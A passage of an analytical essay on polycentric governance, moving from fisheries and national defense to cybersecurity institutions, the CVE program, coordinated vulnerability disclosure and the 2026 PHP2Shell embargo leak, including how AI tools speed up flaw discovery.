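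Maine's green sea urchins show how quickly this can happen. Johnson, Wilson and colleagues trace the history in *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons*. Japan's urchin stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s, and its buyers turned to suppliers farther and farther away until they reached Maine in 1987. Fishermen there landed 1.4 million pounds that year, after two years with no recorded catch. By 1993 they were landing about 42 million pounds.

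Maine began requiring special permits in 1992 and set a minimum size the next year. It stopped issuing new licenses in 1994, when nearly 3,000 divers and boat operators were already harvesting urchins. In 1996, three years after the peak, it set up co-management, in which users share responsibility with the government. A council of industry members and two independent scientists advised the state. But the catch kept falling, and in 2009 it was 1.45 million pounds, less than 4% of the peak.

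Johnson and colleagues argue that Maine managed the urchins at the wrong scale. The state divided its coast into two zones, but urchins feed and recover on individual underwater ledges, over distances of tens to a couple of hundred meters. A diver who left urchins on a ledge to grow couldn't stop the next diver from taking them. This explanation comes largely from interviews with a few fishermen, a buyer and two government scientists, so it is more of a hypothesis than a finding. The researchers contrast the urchins with Maine's lobsters, where management works at several scales that roughly match both the resource and the groups that fish it.

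Timing is the most worrying problem for defense. New export markets almost always surprise fishery managers, and Berkes and colleagues concluded that institutions to restrain harvesting must exist before the resource is at risk. Hospitals that start negotiating common rules after the first wave of attacks would be as late as Maine was in 1992. They would also have less time to respond, because attackers can reach new victims much faster than fishing fleets can reach new fishing grounds, and AI shortens that time further.

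Defense is harder in one respect than managing Maine's fishery, because the state could license harvesters and they had no interest in defeating its managers. The institutions failed even so. Fisheries can sometimes slow roving bandits down, however. *Linkages and multilevel systems for matching governance and ecology*, a 2010 follow-up, proposes combining property rights with institutions at several levels. The equivalent in defense would be for each organization to control access to its own systems while larger bodies deal with attackers who move between them.

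### Defense as a bundle of goods

Coyne and Goodman (2020) argue in *Polycentric Defense* that national defense is a bundle of different goods, although economists usually treat it as a single public good that only a state can supply. Protecting a marathon from a bomber, a city from missiles, and a country from invasion are different tasks that affect different numbers of people. A metal detector protects only the building it stands in. Even missile defense looks less like a national public good when each missile is considered separately, because the same interceptor can't protect New York and Los Angeles at once.

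Coyne and Goodman claim four benefits for supplying these goods through many independent centers. One is that people on the spot can act quickly on what they know. On September 11, 2001, the passengers on United Flight 93 organized against their hijackers while the federal government was still struggling to respond. Coyne and Goodman add that security depends on public participation in any case, since people have to lock their doors and report suspicious behavior.

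Another claimed benefit is competition and experimentation. During the civil rights movement, Black activists could not rely on the state to protect them from racist violence, so some communities organized their own armed guards. Coyne and Goodman also expect a polycentric system to be more robust, because one unit can fail without bringing down the rest. The last claimed benefit is that a polycentric system spreads power. The National Security Agency, for example, can use its skill in cryptography to protect Americans or to spy on them, and people who encrypt their own messages depend less on which it chooses. In an earlier article, *Lobotomizing the Defense Brain*, Coyne objected to models that assume a benevolent and all-powerful planner.

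The point about scale is convincing and agrees with the police studies. The case for the four benefits is weaker, because Coyne and Goodman rely mostly on examples in which independent defenders succeeded and don't count the cases in which such defenders failed. Flight 93 also shows the limits of local action. The passengers kept the plane from its target, but only after airport security had failed, and everyone on board died.

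The claim about robustness holds only where the units don't all depend on the same software. Competition can also reward the wrong kind of protection, because a visible burglar alarm may send the burglar next door. In Coyne and Goodman's own example, Lojack, a hidden transmitter for tracking stolen cars, deters thieves from stealing any car because they can't tell which cars have one. That makes Lojack better for the public than a visible alarm, but it also gives each owner a reason to leave buying it to others.

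Coyne and Goodman argue that people can defend a whole nation without a state to compel them, and they cite Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's study of 323 resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns were nearly twice as likely as violent ones to achieve full or partial success. This is good evidence that free riding doesn't always defeat mass movements. But the study doesn't compare polycentric with centralized defense, because a nonviolent campaign can have a central leadership and a violent one can have many independent groups.

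### Ukraine's defense against Russia

Ukraine is a harder test because its attacker is a large state with a stronger conventional army. *Polycentric defense, Ukraine style* uses the same framework to explain why the country held out when many experts expected it to fall. Three of the four benefits are again local knowledge, experimentation and the lack of a single point of failure. The fourth, which replaces Coyne and Goodman's dispersal of power, is that polycentric defense encourages a wide variety of people to join the armed forces and contribute to the war effort. This change is important because people who join the armed forces come under a national command.

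Ukrainian civic organizations raised billions of dollars for equipment ranging from armored vests to helicopters, according to Just Security, and stepped in when the government lacked money, speed or expertise. Keudel and Huss (2026) report that many municipalities also kept up their regular administration and decision-making during the invasion, and credit the country's resilience to state and non-state actors working together. *Polycentric Governance In Practice*, which draws on a wartime survey of 204 local authorities, interviews and focus groups, found evidence of three polycentric mechanisms operating locally. This evidence is stronger than anecdotes, but it concerns how local authorities handled the crisis and does little to show who stopped the Russian army.

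The division of labor in Ukraine's air defense has changed. In the fall of 2024, officials in Kyiv dismissed a proposal to let private owners of critical infrastructure pay for and operate limited air defenses. CEPA, a policy institute, reports that they considered it unrealistic and an improper mixture of civil and military roles. By the end of 2025, Russia was launching as many as 800 drones a night, and Ukraine had far more interception equipment and trained operators. The government then allowed private air defenses. This supports the argument about scale, since a power company can sensibly guard its own plant against drones. But such a company still needed the state's permission, and it could not have stopped ballistic missiles. Ukraine has relied on Patriot systems supplied by foreign governments for that.

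Ukraine's defense may have owed much to a central army and foreign arms rather than to local organization. Ukraine fought with conscripts, a national budget and a general staff, and its allies sent artillery, ammunition and intelligence. Volunteers, municipalities, soldiers and foreign suppliers acted at the same time in one country, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. A better test would compare similar towns that had the same military support but different amounts of local organization.

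The objection refutes any claim that independent groups could have held off Russia by themselves. It is weaker against the claim that Ukraine did better with these groups than it would have done with the army alone, which seems likely. Polycentric defense also allows for a strong national army, as long as other centers can act without waiting for its orders.

Foreign help was also polycentric, since no single authority could order all of Ukraine's allies to send weapons. Each government decided for itself how far to commit. Lanoszka and Becker (2023) study the politics behind this aid in *The art of partial commitment*. Because Ukraine had several suppliers, it could turn to another when one hesitated. But when only a few countries could provide a weapon, Ukraine had to wait for them to decide.

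## How legal and governance scholars applied the idea to cybersecurity

Scott Shackelford was among the first to apply polycentric governance to cybersecurity. He is a legal scholar at Indiana University, where the Ostroms had their research workshop. He has also written about the high seas and outer space, where no country is in charge, and he saw a similar gap online.

In *Toward Cyberpeace*, Shackelford (2013) argued that existing methods of managing cyberattacks were failing, while more and more countries favored government control of both cybersecurity and the internet. He proposed polycentric governance instead, with communities organizing themselves and regulators acting at several levels. His 2014 book, *Managing Cyber Attacks in International Law, Business, and Relations*, uses the same framework to rethink internet governance.

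### Who runs the internet

Shackelford's main examples are three organizations that help run the internet in very different ways. Volunteers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) write the internet's technical standards. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit that the US government set up in 1998, coordinates domain names and enforces its policies through contracts. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments.

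In *On Climate Change and Cyber Attacks*, Shackelford (2016) places models of Internet governance on a scale. The IETF is at the bottom-up end, ICANN is near the middle, and the state-led approach that Russia and China prefer is at the other end. He writes that supporters of polycentric governance prefer institutions that emerge on their own, like the IETF, to designed, centralized ones, like ICANN.

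But an informal system can still leave one person with a lot of power. Thousands of independent networks relied on a single point of control, the master file of the Domain Name System, which turns the name of a website into the numerical address of a computer. Jon Postel, an internet pioneer, had long looked after that file. On January 28, 1998, he redirected queries from the system's main server to his own computer at the University of Southern California. He called it a test, and few people noticed, but with a few keystrokes he could have made every dot-com address disappear for much of the world. A White House adviser phoned to warn that Postel and his university would be liable, and the test ended within days. The government then kept control of the master file and licensed it to ICANN.

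Other governments wanted a larger share of that control. At an ITU conference in Dubai in 2012, 89 of the 193 member states signed a final text. An attached nonbinding resolution gave all governments an equal role in governing the internet. Two years later, Russia wanted the ITU to allocate internet addresses, but the plan failed.

Shackelford thinks this "fractured system of governance" has made the internet less secure, yet he also recommends having many authorities. These views are consistent if the internet has plenty of independent authorities but too few shared rules, which would make it fragmented rather than polycentric. His proposal would then mostly be to connect existing authorities.

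### The mix of tools

Shackelford would combine laws, norms, markets, software design, self-regulation and cooperation between governments to improve cybersecurity. Each has weaknesses, but he expects them to work better together than any would alone.

A company that makes internet-connected cameras shows how the tools might combine. A 2018 California law required such companies to build "reasonable" security features into their devices from January 2020. "Reasonable" is vague, but courts gradually define it case by case. For guidance, the company can consult a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency. It can also join the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which seeks to set a norm against member companies using their own products to attack critical civilian infrastructure. It may lose customers if its cameras have a bad reputation.

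Shackelford also borrows Elinor Ostrom's argument that global agreements may not work well without national, regional and local efforts to support them. He uses her eight design principles too, though in *Governing the Internet of Everything* (Shackelford, 2019) he accepts that only some of them suit connected devices. Ostrom reportedly regretted the confusion that the phrase "design principles" caused, and suggested "best practices" instead.

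The principle of clear boundaries is hard to apply because devices of many kinds connect to one another. Shackelford suggests dividing them into smaller communities whose members can trust each other. He also suggests having companies such as Microsoft monitor whether others follow industry norms, with courts doing some of the monitoring through lawsuits. Microsoft has the expertise, but Ostrom's monitors answered to the people they watched or belonged to the same group. Microsoft's competitors and customers don't elect it, and it sells some of the software that needs monitoring.

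Shackelford discusses the principle that benefits should match contributions by citing a study of how investors react to cyberattacks. When an attack exposed personal financial information, the company's shares lost about 1.1% of their value on average, or $607 million. The fall was about 6 percentage points larger if there was no sign that the board had paid attention to managing risk. Shackelford reasons that if such losses don't persuade companies to spend more on security, the market is failing and the government should step in. However, the size of the loss doesn't show whether the market is failing, because a company could lose $607 million and still have too little reason to protect itself if its customers and business partners lost much more.

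### What evidence Shackelford offers

Much of the case depends on examples of companies and governments that already do what Shackelford recommends. In *How Businesses Can Promote Cyber Peace*, Shackelford, Fort and Prenkert point out that private organizations run about 90% of America's critical infrastructure, such as power and communications. They argue that leading companies can set norms that others copy, citing Microsoft's security practices and the NIST framework, which private companies helped write.

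Shackelford and colleagues also mention a Japanese program against bots, which are programs that let criminals control other people's computers. By June 2009, 77 internet providers had joined, covering about two-thirds of broadband customers. The providers said they joined out of social responsibility and because they expected good publicity. This is evidence that companies will sometimes pay for protection that mostly benefits others. But about a third of customers had a provider that stayed out, and good publicity may be a weaker motive for companies unknown to the public. Shackelford and colleagues admit that business action may not be enough by itself.

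The goal of this approach is "positive cyber peace", which means more than an absence of attacks. In a later chapter, also called *Governing the Internet of Everything*, Shackelford describes it as a network of rules at several levels that would reduce the threat of online conflict, crime and espionage until it was comparable to other business and national security risks. He concedes that success will be hard to recognize, because some attacks would continue even then. This makes the theory difficult to test, since people could disagree about whether the goal was any closer.

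In their national cybersecurity strategies, governments appeared more willing to promise cooperation than to impose rules. Shackelford and Kastelic (2016), in *Toward a State-Centric Cyber Peace*, analyzed 34 of these strategies and saw a growing consensus that countries bear more responsibility for security. In an earlier version of the analysis, 56% of governments treated information sharing as a key part of managing the threat, and 44% said partnerships with private companies were necessary. Only 24% mentioned the importance of regulating critical infrastructure, and 12% discussed international partnerships to protect it.

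### The comparison with climate change

Shackelford thinks cybersecurity can learn from climate policy because both involve huge numbers of people, weak enforcement and free riding. Countries first tried to negotiate climate commitments from the top down through the United Nations, but the talks stalled at the 2009 Copenhagen conference, partly because China and some other countries refused to let inspectors check their compliance. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own voluntary plan but is legally required to update it and report publicly on its progress, so countries that do little risk embarrassment.

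Smaller groups can also move faster. An agreement among the largest emitters covers much of the problem without requiring nearly 200 governments to agree. But Shackelford notes that such a group can leave out the poor countries that climate change will hurt most. Poor countries could likewise fall behind in cybersecurity unless richer ones share money and technology. He also warns that a system with many authorities and no clear hierarchy can end in gridlock, and he finds it hard to imagine billions of internet users organizing themselves as farmers on a canal do.

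A more basic problem with the comparison is that cutting emissions is a summation task, while parts of cybersecurity are closer to weakest-link tasks. Any country that cuts emissions helps a little even if its neighbor does nothing. But if 150 countries prosecute online criminals, the criminals can work from one of the others, and Shackelford himself notes that some countries are becoming havens for them. Criminals can also change their methods to get around defenses, unlike a coal plant under a climate agreement. The lesson about public reporting probably still applies, because embarrassment can influence a government that cares about its reputation. It is less clear that a patchwork of voluntary plans would protect anyone from criminals who look for the gaps.

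### Regime complexes and networks

Other scholars described cybersecurity in a similar way without starting from the Ostroms' work. Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for several sets of rules and institutions that deal with the same issue without a clear hierarchy among them. Robert Keohane and David Victor applied the term to climate policy, and Joseph Nye to the internet in *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (2014).

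Nye mapped about 20 kinds of institution, including technical standards bodies such as the IETF, incident response groups such as FIRST, intelligence alliances, trade agreements, police cooperation, human rights law and the decisions of internet companies. According to a later summary by Brenden Kuerbis and Farzaneh Badiei, Nye concluded that governance is fragmented across issues such as crime, privacy and war, and that a single overarching system of rules is unlikely to emerge. His map is broader than most because it covers anything that affects online activity, but it doesn't show how much each institution does or whether it takes the others into account.

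In *Internet Security and Networked Governance in International Relations*, Mueller, Schmidt and Kuerbis looked more closely at how cooperation happens. They define networked governance as a lasting but voluntary system of negotiation in which actors who depend on one another can cooperate or act alone, with no authority above them. They studied the security of internet routing, which is how networks decide where to send traffic, and the response to Conficker, malicious software that took over many computers.

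Computers infected with Conficker looked for instructions at website names generated by a formula. Volunteers from about 30 organizations worked out the formula and registered the names before the criminals could use them. They needed help from the companies that run domains such as dot-com, and ICANN brought in the operators of many national domains. The effort largely cut the criminals off from the infected machines. ICANN then created a quick way for domain operators to get an exemption from their contracts during an emergency.

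Mueller and colleagues concluded that such cases cast doubt on the idea that security concerns must lead to more hierarchy. The response to Conficker supports their conclusion, since no government ran it. Still, the volunteers could not have carried it out without a few companies that controlled the relevant domains, and ICANN's contracts gave it a position that ordinary volunteers lacked.

### A map of cybersecurity institutions

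Kuerbis and Badiei, in *Mapping the cybersecurity institutional landscape* (2017), tried to count the providers of security. They divided institutions into markets, where people buy and sell; networks, where they cooperate voluntarily; and hierarchies, where an authority can compel them.

| Type | Examples | What Kuerbis and Badiei counted |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | Security companies, insurers | About 14,700 companies |
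| Networks | The IETF, groups that fight spam | 28 organizations or groups |
| Hierarchies run by states | Laws, orders, regulations | 145 national policies |
| Private hierarchies | ICANN, regional address registries | 6 organizations |

Among companies whose country could be identified, 59% had their headquarters in the United States and about 2.5% in China, Brazil and Russia combined. Most of the companies had 50 or fewer employees. The networks ranged from small groups of individuals to the IETF, with about 6,000 participants. Of the 145 national policies, only 15 dated from before the late 1990s.

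Kuerbis and Badiei concluded that markets and networks are strong and that hierarchies have a more limited role. The totals alone can't support this, because one law may bind thousands of companies. The company database also relied partly on entries from companies and volunteers, and the researchers found that it was missing many firms. It may well have missed more in China or Russia than in the United States.

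Two of Kuerbis and Badiei's case studies cover attempts to prevent attacks by building security into the internet's infrastructure. One was DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the Domain Name System so that a computer can check that an answer is genuine. American agencies funded the research, the IETF wrote the standard, and ICANN required operators of new domains to use it, but relatively few internet providers were checking the signatures when they wrote. RPKI, a similar system for routing, also had official support but weak demand.

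These cases test the proposal in *Hacking the Planet, the Dalai Lama, and You* (Craig and Shackelford, 2015) to manage flaws in the internet's infrastructure, protocols and code through action at multiple levels. DNSSEC had action at several levels and still struggled. This is probably because a signature protects nobody until someone checks it, and a provider that starts checking pays the cost itself while sharing the benefit with its customers. Adding another authority doesn't help unless it gives providers more reason to check.

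Cooperation worked better after an attack had begun. Since 2010, Microsoft had used American courts at least ten times to disrupt botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals control remotely. The courts ordered companies in the United States to block the criminals' servers, but could only ask companies elsewhere to help. In the Netherlands, 14 internet providers with 90% of the market worked together to deal with infected computers. In both cases, the companies had their own reasons to act, because botnets harmed Microsoft's customers and clogged the providers' networks.

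The result was similar for Internet routing. Network operators can post their routes in a public registry, but many entries are incomplete or wrong, and each operator depends on the others to keep theirs up to date. Commercial services instead compare a paying customer's routes with the traffic they observe and warn the customer when something looks wrong. The customer has a strong incentive to give accurate information, which the service keeps confidential. This solves the incentive problem for paying customers, but operators who can't afford the service get no warning.

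Two successes and two disappointments are too few to show that responding to attacks generally works better than preventing them. Successful responses are also easier to observe, because people can see when a botnet goes offline but not when good infrastructure has prevented an attack.

### Whether cyberspace is a commons

The political scientist Mark Raymond objected in 2012 that the internet is not a commons. If he is right, the principles that Ostrom found in fisheries and irrigation systems may not apply to it. It is hard to keep people from using a common-pool resource, but an internet provider can disconnect a customer who doesn't pay, and a company can require a password. One person's use of a website also usually doesn't make it less useful to others.

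Shackelford has partly accepted this. In *The Future of Frontiers* (Shackelford, 2020), he says that people don't always use the label "global commons" accurately. His chapter on connected devices describes the internet as a mixture of different kinds of goods. A smart speaker is a private good. An online community that chooses its members is a club good, which members can share but outsiders can't use. Some people regard cybersecurity as a public good, like national defense. He still compares cyberspace to the atmosphere because heavier use can make things worse for everyone, as when each new device with poor security gives attackers another way in. The comparison is limited because people can build new networks but not a new atmosphere.

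Even with that reply, the comparison holds for only some problems. An insecure camera that helps criminals overwhelm a website harms other users, but this is more like pollution than overfishing. The owner is failing to pay for a precaution whose benefits go to strangers, rather than taking too much of something scarce.

Polycentric governance doesn't require a common-pool resource. The Ostroms first used the idea for city services such as policing, which are not common-pool resources. Raymond's objection is therefore a reason to be careful with the eight principles, particularly those about how much of a resource each user may take, but not a reason to prefer a single controller.

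### Whether the label predicts anything

Kuerbis and Badiei raised a different objection. They accept that polycentric governance describes complicated arrangements well, but say it doesn't explain why people end up with one arrangement instead of another. Shackelford's own account shows the difficulty. He says that having many authorities can encourage flexibility and experiments but can also cause gridlock, so either result can be called polycentric. The same worry applies to later proposals for polycentric governance of AI.

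Kuerbis and Badiei prefer an explanation based on transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, making agreements and enforcing them. On this view, people choose a market, a network or a hierarchy partly to keep those costs low. This helps explain why operators pay for route monitoring instead of relying on a public registry, where each depends on information from many others.

Supporters of the Ostroms can rightly reply that the design principles lead to predictions. Baggio and colleagues found that successful fisheries, forests and irrigation systems had about twice as many of the principles as failed ones. Researchers could do the same for cybersecurity by recording which principles were present in, say, 60 information-sharing groups and then checking which groups lasted and which reduced losses. Shackelford's examples from Microsoft and NIST don't test the principles this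 way, because they don't include groups that followed the principles and failed.

Kuerbis and Badiei's objection partly applies to their own work. They acknowledge that researchers still need to find out whether different arrangements produce different levels of security. We can know why companies choose to pay for monitoring without knowing whether their networks suffer fewer attacks.

### Partnerships that the state controls

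Critics argue that public-private partnerships can leave all the authority with the state, though governments often cite them as proof of shared responsibility for security. In a typical partnership, officials and companies exchange warnings, hold joint exercises and plan their response to an attack. Madeline Carr argued in 2016 that partnerships in national cybersecurity strategies mainly serve goals that governments set. Rebecca Slayton and Aaron Clark-Ginsberg found that even well-developed partnerships to protect critical infrastructure tend to reproduce existing inequalities of power.

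Sukma's *Partnerships without polycentricity* (2026) is the most direct test of this criticism. It compares the national cybersecurity strategies of Australia, Japan and Singapore. Sukma marked passages in each document that matched any of 22 codes, producing 573 coded segments. Some codes covered partnerships, and three others covered features of polycentric governance, namely the involvement of many parties, decentralized decision-making and overlapping jurisdictions. A passage could receive codes of both kinds.

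| | Japan (2021) | Australia (2023) | Singapore (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded segments | 251 | 222 | 100 |
| References to partnerships | 16 | 22 | 6 |
| References to polycentric governance | 47 | 28 | 18 |
| Decentralized decision-making | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlapping jurisdictions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the references to polycentric governance concerned the involvement of many parties. For these references, Sukma required evidence that companies had some formal role in making rules, and counted mere advice to the government as partnership. A passage with both the general code and the more specific one counted twice, so the totals for polycentric governance look too large next to those for partnerships.

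Japan's government planned to work with industry and universities through joint research and other programs, but it kept control of the overall direction. Australia emphasized partnerships the most, including shared investment and plans for responding to attacks, but its government still set the priorities and standards. Singapore said less about partnerships at home and more about cooperation with its Southeast Asian neighbors. Sukma concluded that partnerships can coexist with polycentric governance but don't produce it.

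That conclusion is convincing as a point about definitions, because a company that shares warnings with a ministry doesn't gain any power to make decisions. It also corrects the optimistic reading of the earlier survey, in which 44% of governments said they needed private partners. However, Sukma's own labels go further than the results support. Sukma describes Japan's approach as "technocratic polycentricity", and the article's conclusion refers to overlapping jurisdictions and decentralized decision-making, although no passage received either code. Sukma explains that such references are interpretations of the passages about involving many parties.

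The zeros are less conclusive than they look. One person did all the coding and rechecked about 15% of the segments, so nobody knows whether a second coder would have agreed. The study also covers only three wealthy countries, which can't represent the whole region. More importantly, Sukma studied what governments wrote, and says the results don't show how governance works in practice. A national strategy is mostly a central government's plan for its own work, so the government has little reason to list the powers that courts, local governments and private companies already hold.

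Sukma regards the American system as truly polycentric because it has independent regulators, a legislature that oversees agencies, courts that can review agency decisions, and self-governing private bodies. Australia and Japan also have courts and legislatures, and Australia's states have their own governments. By that standard, both countries might look considerably more polycentric than their strategies suggest. Sukma recommends interviews and detailed studies of particular events as the next step. For example, researchers could study a single attack on a power company to find out who could give orders and who could refuse them.

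## Shared rules for finding, naming and fixing software flaws

Researchers, companies, volunteers and government agencies in dozens of countries follow much the same procedure when they find a software flaw, although nobody has authority over them all. Under this procedure, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the people who can fix the flaw and publishes it only after an agreed delay.

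This is a compromise. A researcher who published a flaw at once would help attackers before there was a fix. One who told only the vendor might wait years for a fix, because customers can't complain about a flaw they have never heard of.

### From private report to public fix

*A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), from the PHP Foundation, advises volunteers who maintain free software to reply quickly when a researcher privately reports a flaw, even if they have no news yet, and to promise only dates they can keep. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, and the foundation is a nonprofit that supports it. GitHub, where many volunteers keep their code, offers a private space for these conversations, but it has no field for a publication date, so the researcher and the maintainer have to agree on one themselves.

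The researcher usually has a deadline for publishing the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes after 45 days, and Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days. Each group chose its own deadline. The deadlines work because the researcher can publish even if the vendor hasn't fixed the flaw, which gives a slow vendor a reason to hurry.

When many companies distribute the same code, each needs time to fix its own version. They receive details of a flaw early under an embargo, a promise to publish nothing before a set time. If one company released its fix first, attackers could compare the new version with the old one and work out the flaw while the other companies' customers were still exposed.

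In the meantime, an authorized body reserves a CVE number so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name. GCVE's *CVE-2025-6491* (2025), an entry in a public catalog, lists PHP itself as the body that assigned the number. PHP reserved it on June 22, 2025, and published the flaw three weeks later. Most flaws also get a severity score from 0 to 10, on a scale maintained by FIRST, the association of incident response teams. The score reflects how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do, but not how likely anyone is to try. In November 2026, a separate forecasting model gave the PHP flaw about a 1% chance of exploitation.

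Finally, the maintainers publish the fix and other people spread the news. After PHP released several fixes in July 2026, an Oracle engineer passed them on to a public mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *PHP 30 July 2026 security releases*). Users still have to install them. Debian's page *CVE-2026-7260* covers another PHP flaw, which could crash the program. One edition of Debian, a free operating system, had a fixed version of PHP in its security archive while the version in its main archive was still vulnerable. The same page links the flaw's number to records at Red Hat, Ubuntu, SUSE and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Without that number, a hospital warned by three suppliers might not know whether the warnings concerned the same flaw.

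Governments have mostly endorsed these customs rather than invented them. In July 2026, American, Japanese, British and Dutch agencies issued joint guidance on setting up disclosure programs (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

### Many issuers, one list

The CVE list began in 1999 at MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. Two MITRE researchers proposed a common list because security tools used different names for the same flaw. By 2025, more than 450 organizations in about 40 countries could assign CVE numbers to flaws, mostly in their own products. "Root" organizations recruit and supervise these issuers, and an issuer of last resort handles software that no other issuer covers. A researcher can appeal if a company refuses to number a flaw in its own product. The arrangement follows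 two of Elinor Ostrom's design principles, nesting and an easily accessible way to settle disputes.

A board guides the CVE Program. The attendance list in the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August includes people from MITRE, GitHub, the software companies F5 and Black Duck, a hackers' group in Austin, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for the program.

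One drawback of letting so many bodies issue CVE numbers is that they apply different standards. The Linux kernel's developers assign a number to almost any fix that might affect security, while other issuers are more selective. A rise in the number of CVEs therefore doesn't prove that software has become less safe.

A second American agency, NIST, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. Many defenders depend on this information, and security software uses the product lists to identify which of a company's machines need attention. In early 2024, NIST cut back this work sharply, and thousands of flaws waited for analysis. CISA began adding some of the missing information itself, which shows the value of having a second body able to do the job. But both agencies depend on the same government for their budgets.

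### The contract that nearly lapsed

On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the CVE Board that its contract to run the CVE program would expire the next day. Hundreds of organizations could issue CVE numbers, but they all relied on MITRE's systems and one US contract. CISA extended the contract at the last moment, for 11 months, and later said the problem had been contract administration rather than a shortage of money.

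The scare encouraged several alternatives. Some of the board's members announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit meant to take over the program and end its dependence on one government. Luxembourg's incident response center launched GCVE, which lets participating organizations issue numbers without getting them from a central body. GCVE also keeps existing CVE numbers under its own prefix, so the PHP flaw mentioned above is GCVE-0-2025-6491 there. In May, ENISA opened the European Vulnerability Database, which EU law had required before the crisis. It gives flaws European numbers but lists the CVE numbers beside them, and ENISA is itself an authorized CVE issuer.

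None of these has replaced the original. CISA and MITRE were both still on the board in August 2026, five months after the extension was due to end. In June, lawmakers were preparing to write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning Congress that rigid rules could keep the program from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law could make another lapse less likely, but it would also tie a list used worldwide more closely to one government.

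CISA has meanwhile tried to improve the records. The plan it published in September met with skepticism, according to Starks (2026) in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*. The plan left out software identifiers, the standard product names that let a computer match a flaw to an installed program. CISA also hadn't released figures on the current quality of the records, which outsiders need to judge whether the plan is working. By November it had a new framework for the program, which O'Flaherty (2026) covers in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*.

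### What AI adds to the workload

New CVEs were already increasing before the latest AI models, from about 40,000 in 2024 to about 48,000 in 2025. Since then, AI has made it much easier to search for flaws. Microsoft fixed a record 570 flaws in its July 2026 update (Muncaster, 2026, *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*). Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, wrote in October that the company had been working through hundreds of disclosures a day for three months (Barnes, 2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*).

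Security teams have to read many reports that turn out to be useless. Between July 1 and mid-October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). That is about seven such reports for each CVE. The team uses AI to check reports and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix.

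NIST has also recognized that its National Vulnerability Database needs to change, and in August it asked the public how to modernize it (Edwards 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*). Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that threats from AI were outpacing traditional ways of managing flaws and that the whole CVE system needed rebuilding.

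AI also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret during an embargo, because it can help others find the same flaw. If outsiders have a 5% chance of finding it each week, it will stay secret for ten weeks about 60% of the time. If better tools raise the weekly chance to 20%, that figure falls to 11%. A long embargo gives vendors time to write a careful fix, but better tools make it more likely that attackers will find the flaw before the fix is ready.

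### PHP2Shell

Two flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, severely strained the procedure in October 2026. They were in the code that manages memory and handles errors, which nearly every visit to a PHP website uses. Under the right conditions, a stranger could run commands on the server without logging in.

PHP's developers had seen the first signs of the flaw in 2024, while fixing something else that an outside audit had found. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs. The security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this a structural failure, and the team is moving to majority votes. Ostrom's herders were protected because each could veto a bad contract, but a similar veto power in PHP's team left a dangerous flaw unfixed.

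Researchers using AI settled the argument by showing that the danger was real. The security firm Calif began an audit on July 30, 2026, through an OpenAI program that gives free software projects access to its restricted cybersecurity models. On August 11, Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and another security firm, Wiz, followed on August 24. Finding flaws is a best-shot task, and the researchers did it well. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, writes that the process was in some ways a model for how researchers and AI companies can work together, until it broke down at the end.

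The PHP Foundation's staff then coordinated a fix that changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, according to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026). Nearly 100 vendors took part in the embargo. Keeping a secret is a weakest-link task, so, as with the 100 laboratories, a leak was more likely than not even if each vendor had a 99% chance of keeping quiet.

The planned release date was October 22. What happened instead is shown below, with times in UTC.

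| October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16th | Chainguard hears that a PHP problem is coming and finds it the same night with an AI model |
| 17th | One of Amazon's decoy servers records the first known attempt to use the flaws |
| 20th, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers start circulating online |
| 20th, later | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake, and copies spread after it deletes the original |
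| 21st, about 02:00 | Amazon sees the first of several sample attacks that day |
| 21st, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed copies of PHP |
| 21st, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix, a day early |
| 24th | An attack succeeds against a researcher's decoy server |
| 25th | The security firm Dream finds traces of a campaign that took over 25 servers |

The leak began with a post on the forum Hacker News. According to Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026), its author cited a "reliable source" and gave the planned date and a severity score of 10 (the real score was 9.2). The security company watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws existed. The forum user later said they hadn't known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. An embargo binds only those who have agreed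 to it, so the vendors couldn't enforce it against someone who had heard the news secondhand.

Chainguard's discovery is more worrying for future embargoes. Lorenc says his company knew only that something was coming and found the flaw overnight by giving an AI model a basic instruction to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. If that is accurate, even a rumor that names the product may be enough for a capable attacker to find the flaw.

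### The dispute over the early release

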